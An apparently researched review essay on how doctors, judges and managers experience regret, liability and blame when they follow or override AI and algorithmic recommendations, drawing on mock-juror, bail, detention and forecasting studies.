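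People who override an algorithm despite discomfort may have cared more about the case from the start. In a survey, this could make overriding seem to increase how responsible people feel.

### When following feels worse

In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) tested whether breaking a workplace norm about AI increases regret. They asked 245 UK adults to imagine being a new employee writing a market report at a consulting firm. Depending on the scenario, the employee saw that colleagues or a manager usually asked an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice on such reports. The employee then used one of the two, and the client was disappointed. Participants rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5, as if it were their own.

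On average, breaking the norm increased regret by 0.25, as norm theory predicts, and using AI increased it by 0.89. But asking an analyst where people normally used AI added almost no regret, which weakens the idea that departing from AI feels worse. It produced average regret of 3.1 to 3.4, almost the same as where asking an analyst was normal. Using AI where people normally asked an analyst produced average regret of about 4.3, compared with 3.8 to 4.0 where AI was normal.

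The employee chose between two advisers and never had to reject a specific recommendation, so this is not quite an override. A doctor who rejects the software's advice may also have no equivalent of the senior analyst to turn to. Some participants blamed the analyst for the poor report, and blaming software may be less satisfying. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) likewise found that observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when someone followed the advice. People may regret using AI partly because there is nobody else to share the blame.

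*Kicking Yourself*, by Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah of Cornell University, presents a more direct challenge. Published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, it examines how people felt after making real choices. According to Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*, participants chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Some first heard from an adviser who knew no more than they did and recommended the worse lottery. In four of the five studies, participants then received the lowest possible prize, 10 cents. Those who had received advice felt more to blame and more in control than those who had decided alone.

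Woolley and Sah explain this by the same kind of "if only" thought that, in norm theory, accounts for regret after an unusual choice. People who gave up the better lottery could easily imagine having kept to their own choice, and that made them feel they had been in control. The effect did not depend on whether they had asked for the advice. It disappeared when the advice matched their own judgement or when they rejected a poor suggestion.

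These studies are unusually relevant because culpability and control are closer to felt responsibility than regret is, and because participants were describing their own decisions. But the stakes were tiny, and the adviser was a human with no special knowledge, which is a poor stand-in for software that has outperformed doctors in trials. Participants could also see that one lottery was better, an important difference from most professional decisions. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow may have no firm opinion to go against. Finally, the main comparison was between people who followed advice and people who received none, so it did not compare following advice with overriding it.

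In the studies, participants who compared the options side by side expected to feel less culpable after following someone else's suggestion, but those who actually experienced a bad result felt more culpable. A doctor asked to imagine both following and overriding an AI may mispredict their feelings in the same way.

### Which alternative comes to mind

These results are easier to reconcile if people feel worst about a bad outcome when they can easily imagine having acted differently. A judge with no firm view who overrides the tool in a court that usually follows it can easily imagine having taken the recommended action. A doctor who thought a patient needed a scan, but followed software that recommended against it, can easily imagine having kept to her first decision. In the terms of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, she compares the result with what her own judgement would have produced,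 so the penalty applies to following the recommendation.

The table sets out what this account predicts after equally bad results.

| Before the decision | "If only..." | What should feel worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has no firm view, and colleagues usually follow the tool | "...I had followed it" | Overriding |
| She has a firm view, and the tool contradicts it | "...I had trusted myself" | Following |
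| She has a firm view, and the tool agrees with it | No obvious alternative | Following should add little guilt |
| The tool has recently failed in similar cases | "...I had learned from last time" | Following |

Research suggests that doing nothing can feel worse than acting after a recent failure. When a football team has just lost, people expect a coach who fields the same players and loses again to feel more regret than one who changes the team and loses again. A Glasgow radiologist who had already found several cancers that the software missed might therefore find it harder to excuse relying on the software again.

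Following a wrong recommendation should often feel worse for experts than for novices, because experts are more likely to have had a firm view of their own. A radiologist who set aside what she knew from a patient's history and earlier scans to accept a wrong result could easily imagine having trusted her own judgment, whereas a trainee who could not interpret the scan without help would have no such obvious alternative.

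However, people can only blame themselves for abandoning a view if they remember having it. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, many of the doctors who changed their decision after seeing the AI's advice did not say that the AI had changed it. A doctor who does not notice the influence may see a bad result as an ordinary mistake of her own, or as one the software also made.

Whether a doctor felt free to refuse the recommendation also matters. Faas and colleagues' volunteers felt less responsible when the system left them only one option. But *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* cites an experiment in which people who had to choose something they did not want regretted it more than people who chose freely. A doctor who reluctantly follows a compulsory recommendation could therefore feel intense regret but little responsibility. If so, using a questionnaire about regret to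 measure her sense of responsibility would overstate it.

Whether overriding or following the algorithm feels worse may also change with time. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Regretted Situations Involving Controllable Versus Uncontrollable Events* describes a tendency to regret actions more in the short term and failures to act more in the long term. If that applies here, a doctor whose override leads to an unnecessary operation may feel worst that week, but if she follows the software's advice and misses a cancer, it may trouble her more as the years pass.

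## How fear of lawsuits and lost reputation enters the decision

A doctor who misses a cancer may face a lawsuit as well as her own regret. In experiments, Americans acting as jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed something that AI had found than on one who had worked without AI. But fellow clinicians thought less of a doctor who relied on AI. Doctors may expect to be judged badly whether they override AI or follow it, but there is very little evidence on whether that expectation changes how responsible they feel.

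### How the law judges a doctor who used AI

Patients who sue for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury, as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* explains. A doctor can therefore be wrong without being liable. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the doctor breached her duty, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts rely heavily on a medical expert they appoint.

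The *standard of care* is the level of care the law requires. American courts traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, adopted the reasonable-physician approach in 2024. UNLV School of Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that, under the Institute's version, custom informs the standard but does not determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* adds that juries can sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards.

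The table shows how a court that relies mainly on custom would probably treat a doctor in each of four cases, and how that might change if doctors came to rely on AI routinely.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Likely result | Exposure now | Exposure if relying on AI becomes standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Follows | No avoidable harm | Low | Low |
| Wrong | Overrides | No avoidable harm | Low | Low |
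| Wrong | Follows | Harm | Low if the advice matched standard care, high if it did not | Lower |
| Right | Overrides | Harm | Low if she gave standard care, high if she did not | Higher |

The law's preference for standard care matters most when AI recommends something unusual. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers a case in which an AI tool recommends a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. If her doctor gives that dose and it harms her, the doctor has departed from standard care because of an AI recommendation. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the paper's conclusion that the safest way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". A doctor who used AI this way would gain little from it when its recommendations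 were better than her own decisions.

If most doctors came to follow such tools, the same woman's doctor might have to explain not prescribing the unusual dose. A doctor who never consulted the tool could also be at risk of liability, particularly where juries can find customary practice negligent.

Medical Economics (2025) quotes one expert's view that physicians "bear the biggest risk", but notes that hospitals can also face claims if they fail to vet and manage the tools they buy.

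### A missed brain bleed

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 adults a written case about a radiologist being sued. In one version, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a cancer in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the participants as "everyday people".

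The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A participant who answered "no" sided with the patient. The table gives the share who did so, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
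| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it calls normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

For the brain bleed, support for the patient rose by almost 17 percentage points when AI had found what the radiologist missed. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", and it is one that outsiders impose on the radiologist for deviating from the AI. When AI had also missed the bleed, support was about six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

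Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. In the brain bleed case, it eliminated the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It helped less in the cancer case, perhaps because participants saw the two medical conditions or their outcomes differently.

The researchers suggest that people tend to think AI is always right and become more forgiving once they learn that it isn't. That explanation fits the 50% figure, which gives a radiologist a good reason to distrust an alarm. It fits the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI sound excellent. Participants may instead have reasoned that the bleed must have been very hard to see if such a good tool missed it.

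In a real trial, the two sides would argue about what these figures meant, and jurors would deliberate before voting. They might also look at the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing it. This is partly *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think something was obvious once we know the answer. If the AI flagged the abnormality, the radiologist's position is worse, because jurors can see that she was warned at the time.

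### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same group, tested whether the way a radiologist used AI would affect the verdict. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with a brain scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage.

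In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. A similar share (56%) sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

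AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants first read that the duty of care requires the skill and knowledge radiologists ordinarily use. Both radiologists had the same images and warning, and made the same mistake. Participants seem to have counted the effort of reading twice, or of forming an independent view, as part of good care.

The study cannot show which of these mattered, because the double reading involved both. To find out, researchers could add a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result. The study also didn't test what happens if the AI misses the bleed. In that case, an early reading could even hurt the radiologist's defence. If she first suspected a bleed and then changed her mind because the AI marked the scan as normal, the record would show that she had been right at first.

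In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a plaintiff would use the disagreement against them. When radiologists avoid disagreeing, patients go through follow-up tests and the worry that comes with them. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who never overrides one will send as many healthy patients for more tests as patients who need them.

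### Accepting or rejecting an unusual dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge doctors who accept or reject an AI system's treatment advice, using the ovarian cancer case devised by Price and colleagues. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They analysed 1,356 of them, having excluded the rest mostly for failing comprehension checks. In the case, an AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating implies less liability.

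Three years later, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. The study also included 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
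| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, participants rated a decision to give either dose 1.22 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants therefore rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice as less reasonable than one who gave five times as much on its advice. Price and colleagues had expected the law to favour standard care, but these participants gave more weight to the AI's recommendation.

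By 2023, the AI's support raised American adults' ratings by only 0.42 points. They may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also worded the question slightly differently. German adults gave the AI's support little weight when the dose was non-standard. German physicians were more lenient overall and rated following the AI about equally reasonable whether or not the dose was standard. About 60 physicians read each version, too few for small differences in their ratings to mean much.

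Participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so on the whole they thought that a reasonable physician could have made most of these decisions. Because every version included an AI, the experiment cannot show whether participants were punishing doctors for overriding it or rewarding them for following it. The brain-bleed experiment could distinguish these explanations because some participants read about a radiologist who had no AI.

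All the patients came to harm, so these cases leave out the doctor's best defence, which is to prevent the injury. Tobia and colleagues point out that if a doctor is very confident the AI's advice would injure her patient, the chance of preventing the injury can outweigh any legal advantage of following the advice.

### How worried clinicians are

Clinicians often say they worry about liability for AI, but the share who say so varies greatly with the question asked. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February. When asked to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, 31% put clear liability rules first, and these rules also had the best average rank. Physicians also rated coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance among the most important conditions for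 adopting a tool.

In a 2025 survey for the Royal College of General Practitioners, 2,108 general practitioners in Britain answered questions about AI. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 89% of those who did not use AI and 80% of those who did were concerned about professional liability and related legal issues. Using AI may have reassured some doctors, as it did the Glasgow radiologists, or less anxious doctors may have been more willing to start using it. The survey's response rate was only 4.95% (RCGP, 2025).

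Other questions produce much lower figures. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, only 20% of 201 physicians named liability as an ethical issue that needed attention, while 39% thought physicians should be accountable for errors due to AI. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which 12% to 85% of respondents raised concerns about accountability for a misdiagnosis. The combined estimate was 38%, but it is of little use because the results varied so widely.

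The questions doctors ask their legal advisers may be a better sign of what troubles them in practice. Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, examined requests for advice to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which serves about 95% of practising physicians in Canada. Of 12,135 advice cases between March 2023 and February 2025, only 46 were about AI, and 40 of those came from family medicine. Many concerned AI scribes, which write up notes from consultations. Doctors asked about patient consent, privacy, and whether a contract with a software company would protect them after an AI-related error.

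Those 46 cases are about 0.4% of the total, which suggests that few doctors were worried enough about the legal risks of AI to call. But doctors have adopted AI quickly since then. In the American Medical Association's survey, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice in 2026, up from 48% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis in 2026, so many of the doctors who worry about liability may be thinking of notes and patient data rather than advice they might override.

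Doctors also worried about lawsuits before AI arrived. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. To show that AI makes this fear worse, researchers would need to compare the same doctors before and after they start using it.

None of these surveys measured how responsible respondents felt. A doctor might worry about being sued over the software's mistake precisely because she does not think the mistake was hers.

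### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

A lawsuit is a remote prospect for most doctors, but their colleagues judge them every day. Colleagues' opinions affect a doctor's career partly because specialists often get patients through referrals from other clinicians.

In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians in the Johns Hopkins health system, mostly physicians, to judge a fictional doctor for their study *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. The doctor always assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended the same new drug. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, used generative AI as the main aid to the decision, or used it to verify the decision.

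Participants rated the clinical skill of the doctor who used no AI at an average of 5.93 on a scale from 1 to 7. The doctor who used AI to verify the decision averaged 4.99, and the one who relied mainly on it averaged 3.79. Ratings of overall competence followed almost the same pattern. The skill score included a rating of how appropriate the recommendation was, so participants probably thought less of identical advice when the doctor had used AI.

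They saw some value in the technology, rating its ability to help the doctor make an accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7 on average, and a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96. Yang and colleagues suggest that people give the tool some of the credit for a good decision and so give the doctor less. This is closely related to decision ownership, but it concerns how much of the decision colleagues attribute to the doctor, which may differ from the doctor's own view.

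The experiment shows that relying on AI's advice hurts a doctor's reputation, but not whether overriding it would be better or worse, because no version had the doctor disagree with the AI. It also didn't test whom participants would blame for harm, because no version included any. Around 4,000 clinicians received the invitation, and those who replied may not have been typical. Attitudes may also have softened as more doctors have used these tools.

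Together with the mock-juror studies, these results suggest that a jury may punish a doctor for overriding AI, while colleagues may think less of her for depending on it. Forming her own view before consulting AI seems to reduce both risks. Colleagues were less critical when the doctor used AI only to verify a decision, and mock jurors were more sympathetic when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

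Doctors might also protect themselves by choosing when to consult AI. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), Tinglong Dai describes a mathematical model in which physicians overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. They have more to gain from advice in uncertain cases, but consulting AI and then overriding it may expose them to legal risk. The model predicts behaviour from assumed incentives, so it is not evidence that doctors do this.

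### From a juror's verdict to a doctor's feelings

A mock juror's verdict is a form of blame, and it can affect how responsible a doctor feels only if she expects similar blame and that expectation changes how she regards her decision. The surveys show that many doctors worry about liability in general, but they did not measure how much doctors thought overriding a recommendation would worsen their legal position. Doctors who don't know about the mock-juror studies may expect a much larger penalty than the studies found, or none.

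There is some evidence that fear of leaving a record of disagreement changes behaviour. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and say whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI the first time. The other three times, they saw results supposedly from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers told them before one of these sessions that the AI's results would not be saved, and before another that the results would be kept on file.

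For eight X-rays of healthy lungs that the AI wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists recommended follow-up 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's results would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought the results would be kept. The researchers assume that agreeing with the AI seems safer to radiologists when its result is on record.

However, most of the increase occurred even when the radiologists believed nobody would keep the AI's result, so the record explains only a small part of the change. The analysis included just five radiologists, so the difference between keeping and deleting the results was about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and could not be sued for a mistake. Bernstein and colleagues recorded their decisions and confidence, but not whether they felt more or less responsible.

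Other evidence of defensive behaviour is weaker still, since Ryan and colleagues only suggested fear of liability as a possible explanation for their results.

The evidence on how liability affects felt responsibility is little more than a few interview remarks, and they differ. The German trainee who would share responsibility only with a legally responsible manufacturer seems to have thought that being responsible and being liable go together. The Belgian radiologist who was resigned to answering for AI's errors seems to have seen liability mainly as a burden.

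Expecting to be held liable could make a professional feel either more or less responsible for a decision. A radiologist who knows she may have to defend a report in court might examine the scan more carefully and feel more strongly that the conclusion is hers. But if she orders a follow-up scan she thinks is unnecessary, only because a lawyer might ask why she ignored the AI, she may feel that the decision wasn't really hers.

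An experiment could test whether fear of lawsuits changes doctors' decisions, their sense of responsibility, or both. Researchers would tell some randomly chosen doctors that their hospital would cover any claim arising from a disagreement with AI, then ask all the doctors how responsible they felt for each decision. If the protected doctors overrode AI more often but felt just as responsible as the others, fear of lawsuits would be changing what doctors do without changing how responsible they feel.

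## Whether following a recommendation protects a professional from blame

A professional who fears blame for overriding an algorithm may hope that following it will protect her. Expecting that protection, acting as if she had it and receiving it from the public are different things. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient after the state began recommending leniency, as they might if they thought the recommendation would reduce the blame they faced. But Americans who read about a judge whose leniency ended in a death blamed the judge at least as much when an algorithm had recommended leniency.

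### What professionals seem to expect

The evidence on expectations about blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York City judges, during recent attempts at bail reform, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a man released from jail on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist said it was hard to ignore software that rates someone as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

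The New York judges were claiming blame protection. The other two examples concern the deviation penalty, which a professional could fear without expecting protection for following the recommendation. The judges also had an unusually good excuse, because a judge who must release someone can truthfully say she had no choice. She could say this less easily about advice she was free to override.

### Kentucky starts recommending leniency

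To learn how judges act, Albright studied a change in Kentucky's bail system. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer employed by the court would phone a judge and describe the case, and the judge would decide on bail within minutes. The officer could also mention whether the state's risk tool rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk.

A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 made the risk level a compulsory part of the call without changing how the tool calculated it. The law also recommended that judges not require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants, a decision Albright calls lenient. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

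The tool scored defendants from 0 to 24, and the state recommended leniency for everyone who scored below 14. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4.

A judge who already knew that a defendant was moderate risk learned nothing more about his risk score from the recommendation. If algorithms affect judges only by informing them, the new law should not have changed her decisions. But if a recommendation makes a bad release less harmful to the judge who ordered it, she should have become more lenient. Albright calls this harm "liability", but the model includes only damage to a judge's reputation, so it is closer to blame than to legal exposure.

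### How large the effect was

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and made two comparisons. One compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation before or after the law. Anything else that made judges more lenient towards everyone that summer would have affected both groups and cancelled out. Relative to the high-risk group, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, from a base of 31%.

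The other comparison used defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but judges received a recommendation only for the first. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation caused only part of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, and those just above were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

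These estimates are upper bounds because officers had not always mentioned the risk level before the law required it, so some judges began receiving the risk level and the recommendation at the same time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If judges who newly heard the label responded to it as other judges did, then judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). New information in the other 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2.

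Albright also examined defendants who were obviously low risk, with a misdemeanour charge and no risk points. A judge could see from those facts alone that such a person was safe to release, so the "low risk" label should have added almost no information, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

| Cases | Base rate of lenient decisions | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
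| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All low- and moderate-risk cases, unadjusted | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| Cases near the cut-off, unadjusted | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| Cases near the cut-off, allowing for new information | 16% | 4.6–6.2 | 30–40% |
| Obviously low-risk misdemeanours | 66% | About 15 | About 22% |

The 30–40% range understates the uncertainty because it does not include sampling error. Kentucky had revised its tool in March 2011, so all of Albright's evidence on judges' earlier behaviour comes from less than three months of cases.

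### Why the judges may have changed

The rise among obviously low-risk defendants is the strongest reason to think that the recommendation did more than inform judges. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the state's recommendation. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature".

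Other explanations also fit. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not doing so protected them. Having to give a reason may have discouraged overrides, although the reason could be very short. Judges may also have learned something about risk from the recommendation. A label such as "moderate" ranks defendants without giving the probability that they will miss court or be arrested again, so a judge could have inferred from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had assumed. This would hardly explain the change for people with no risk points.

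As the invented bail case showed, judges can also release the same defendants whether they fear overriding a recommendation or take comfort in following it. Whatever protection the actual judges expected from following recommendations, it often wasn't enough to persuade them. Even after the law, they required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended against it.

Albright's study used court records, so it measured only judges' behaviour. A judge who released more people after June 2011 may have felt less responsible for them, or she may have felt just as responsible but less exposed to blame.

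### When a release recommendation disappears

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a risk tool that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use when deciding whether to detain noncitizens. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Actual releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

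This is what we would expect if a release recommendation had given officers some protection. Once that option was gone, an officer who wanted to release someone usually had to override a recommendation to detain, which officers almost never did. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule those who tried.

But a recommendation to release cannot have reassured officers much. Hausman reports that before the change, they overrode it and detained the person well over half the time. They seem to have leaned strongly towards detention whatever the tool recommended.

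It is also unclear how much of the fall in releases the missing recommendation caused, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. Officers who saw different scores may have honestly reached different conclusions. Kentucky is the better test because its scores stayed the same.

ICE officers also have less independence than judges. Hausman notes that in one set of criminal bail cases, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. ICE officers answer to supervisors, and they may have read the new software as an instruction to detain more people. An officer who follows the tool may be thinking mainly about her supervisor and little about the public's reaction.

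### What the public thinks of the judge

Surveys have tested whether the public blames judges less for following a recommendation, as judges might hope. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on three representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident.

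The first experiment used samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, while others read that an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison. Everyone rated how much they blamed the judge. The researchers predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase it.

Participants blamed a judge who received an algorithm's recommendation slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the recommendation and about 6% when the judge overrode it. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants did blame the algorithm for recommending probation, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

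These effects were small, and the advice made no difference to whether participants would vote for the judge. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm had a statistically significant effect on blame. The algorithm's advice probably neither protected the judge from blame nor added much to it.

People with the most trust in experts were an exception. They blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than people with the least trust did. Only participants with the highest levels of trust blamed this judge more than a judge who had no advice, and most participants were less trusting than that. A judge whose voters trusted experts strongly might therefore have some reason to fear overriding an algorithm.

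Some participants also thought that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and those participants blamed the judge more. One commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about 66% of the added blame for following the algorithm, but they caution that the estimate is not very robust. The added blame was also too small to distinguish from zero.

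These findings cover only blame by outsiders for one kind of mistake. Participants never read about anyone who was imprisoned unnecessarily.

The public may be more forgiving in other professions. In the cancer experiment by Tobia and colleagues, Americans considered a harmful dose more reasonable when AI had recommended it. People may think that a judge's job requires personal judgement, but that a doctor who consults a good tool is being careful.

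### Why judges might expect protection anyway

Ozer and colleagues' results do not contradict Albright's, because Kentucky's judges could have expected the recommendation to protect them from public blame even if it would not have. They had little opportunity to find out, since few releases end in a publicised death, and when one does, nobody can observe how the public would have reacted without the recommendation.

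The judges may also have been thinking of someone other than the average voter, such as a rival in the next election, a local reporter or the court's own staff. The survey participants read a short, neutral account, whereas an opponent could run an advertisement saying only that the judge ignored a warning. Following a recommendation could help protect a judge from that advertisement even if it didn't change most people's opinion of the judge.

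The survey and Kentucky also differed in who made the recommendation. Computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the survey's algorithm, while in Kentucky elected legislators had decided which scores should lead to release. Voters who dislike a judge deferring to a computer may be more willing to excuse one who does what the legislature asked. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with the same recommendation and telling some participants that it was state policy.

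### Managers with an adviser to blame

A *defensive decision* is one that protects the person making it at the organisation's expense. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested whether managers make such decisions when they have somebody or something to blame. They also asked the managers how responsible they felt, which few studies of working professionals have done.

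The 143 participants were managers from German-speaking countries who controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. They imagined running a business that made walking frames, and they had to forecast its sales for the next year. Each received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The researchers had deliberately made the forecasts poor, and the managers could see how badly earlier ones had turned out.

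Managers whose forecasts missed the sales figure by more than 10% normally had to write a justification to the board, which would also question their competence. Aschauer and colleagues exempted some managers from writing a justification if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it was. The researchers call these managers' advisers "blamable".

| Adviser | Could the manager blame the adviser? | Average adjustment to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
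| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Marketing expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers corrected the bad forecast about half as much when they could blame the human expert for it, and their final forecasts were somewhat worse. Being able to blame the AI did not change how much they corrected its forecast. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that their superiors would accept an AI as a scapegoat.

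Managers also rated their responsibility for the forecast from 1 to 7 before learning the real sales figure. Those with an adviser they could blame felt less responsible than those without one, whether the adviser was human or AI. Managers who could blame the AI therefore felt less responsible, even though their adjustments showed that they followed it no more closely.

The results are only suggestive. The difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the evidence for an increase in forecast error was weaker still. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions, 87 managers remained in the groups without a blamable adviser and only 56 in the groups with one, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The justification that managers were threatened with having to write was also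 only 200 characters long.

Some managers may have wanted to avoid the writing. Aschauer and colleagues reply that laziness would have affected both groups equally, since accepting the AI's forecast also spared managers the work. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same borderline difference between the human and the AI.

The managers' attitudes to AI may also have mattered. Among those who could blame the AI, the half who felt more at ease interacting with AI systems adjusted its forecast by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% for the other half. If this result holds up, people could be more tempted to shift blame onto software that converses like a colleague.

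### Sharing responsibility with a person or a machine

*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) reports an experiment in which 806 people considered a medical or financial decision, rated how responsible a human adviser and an algorithm would be, and then chose between them. They considered the human more responsible, and this made them more likely to choose the human, even after the researchers controlled for how competent each adviser seemed.

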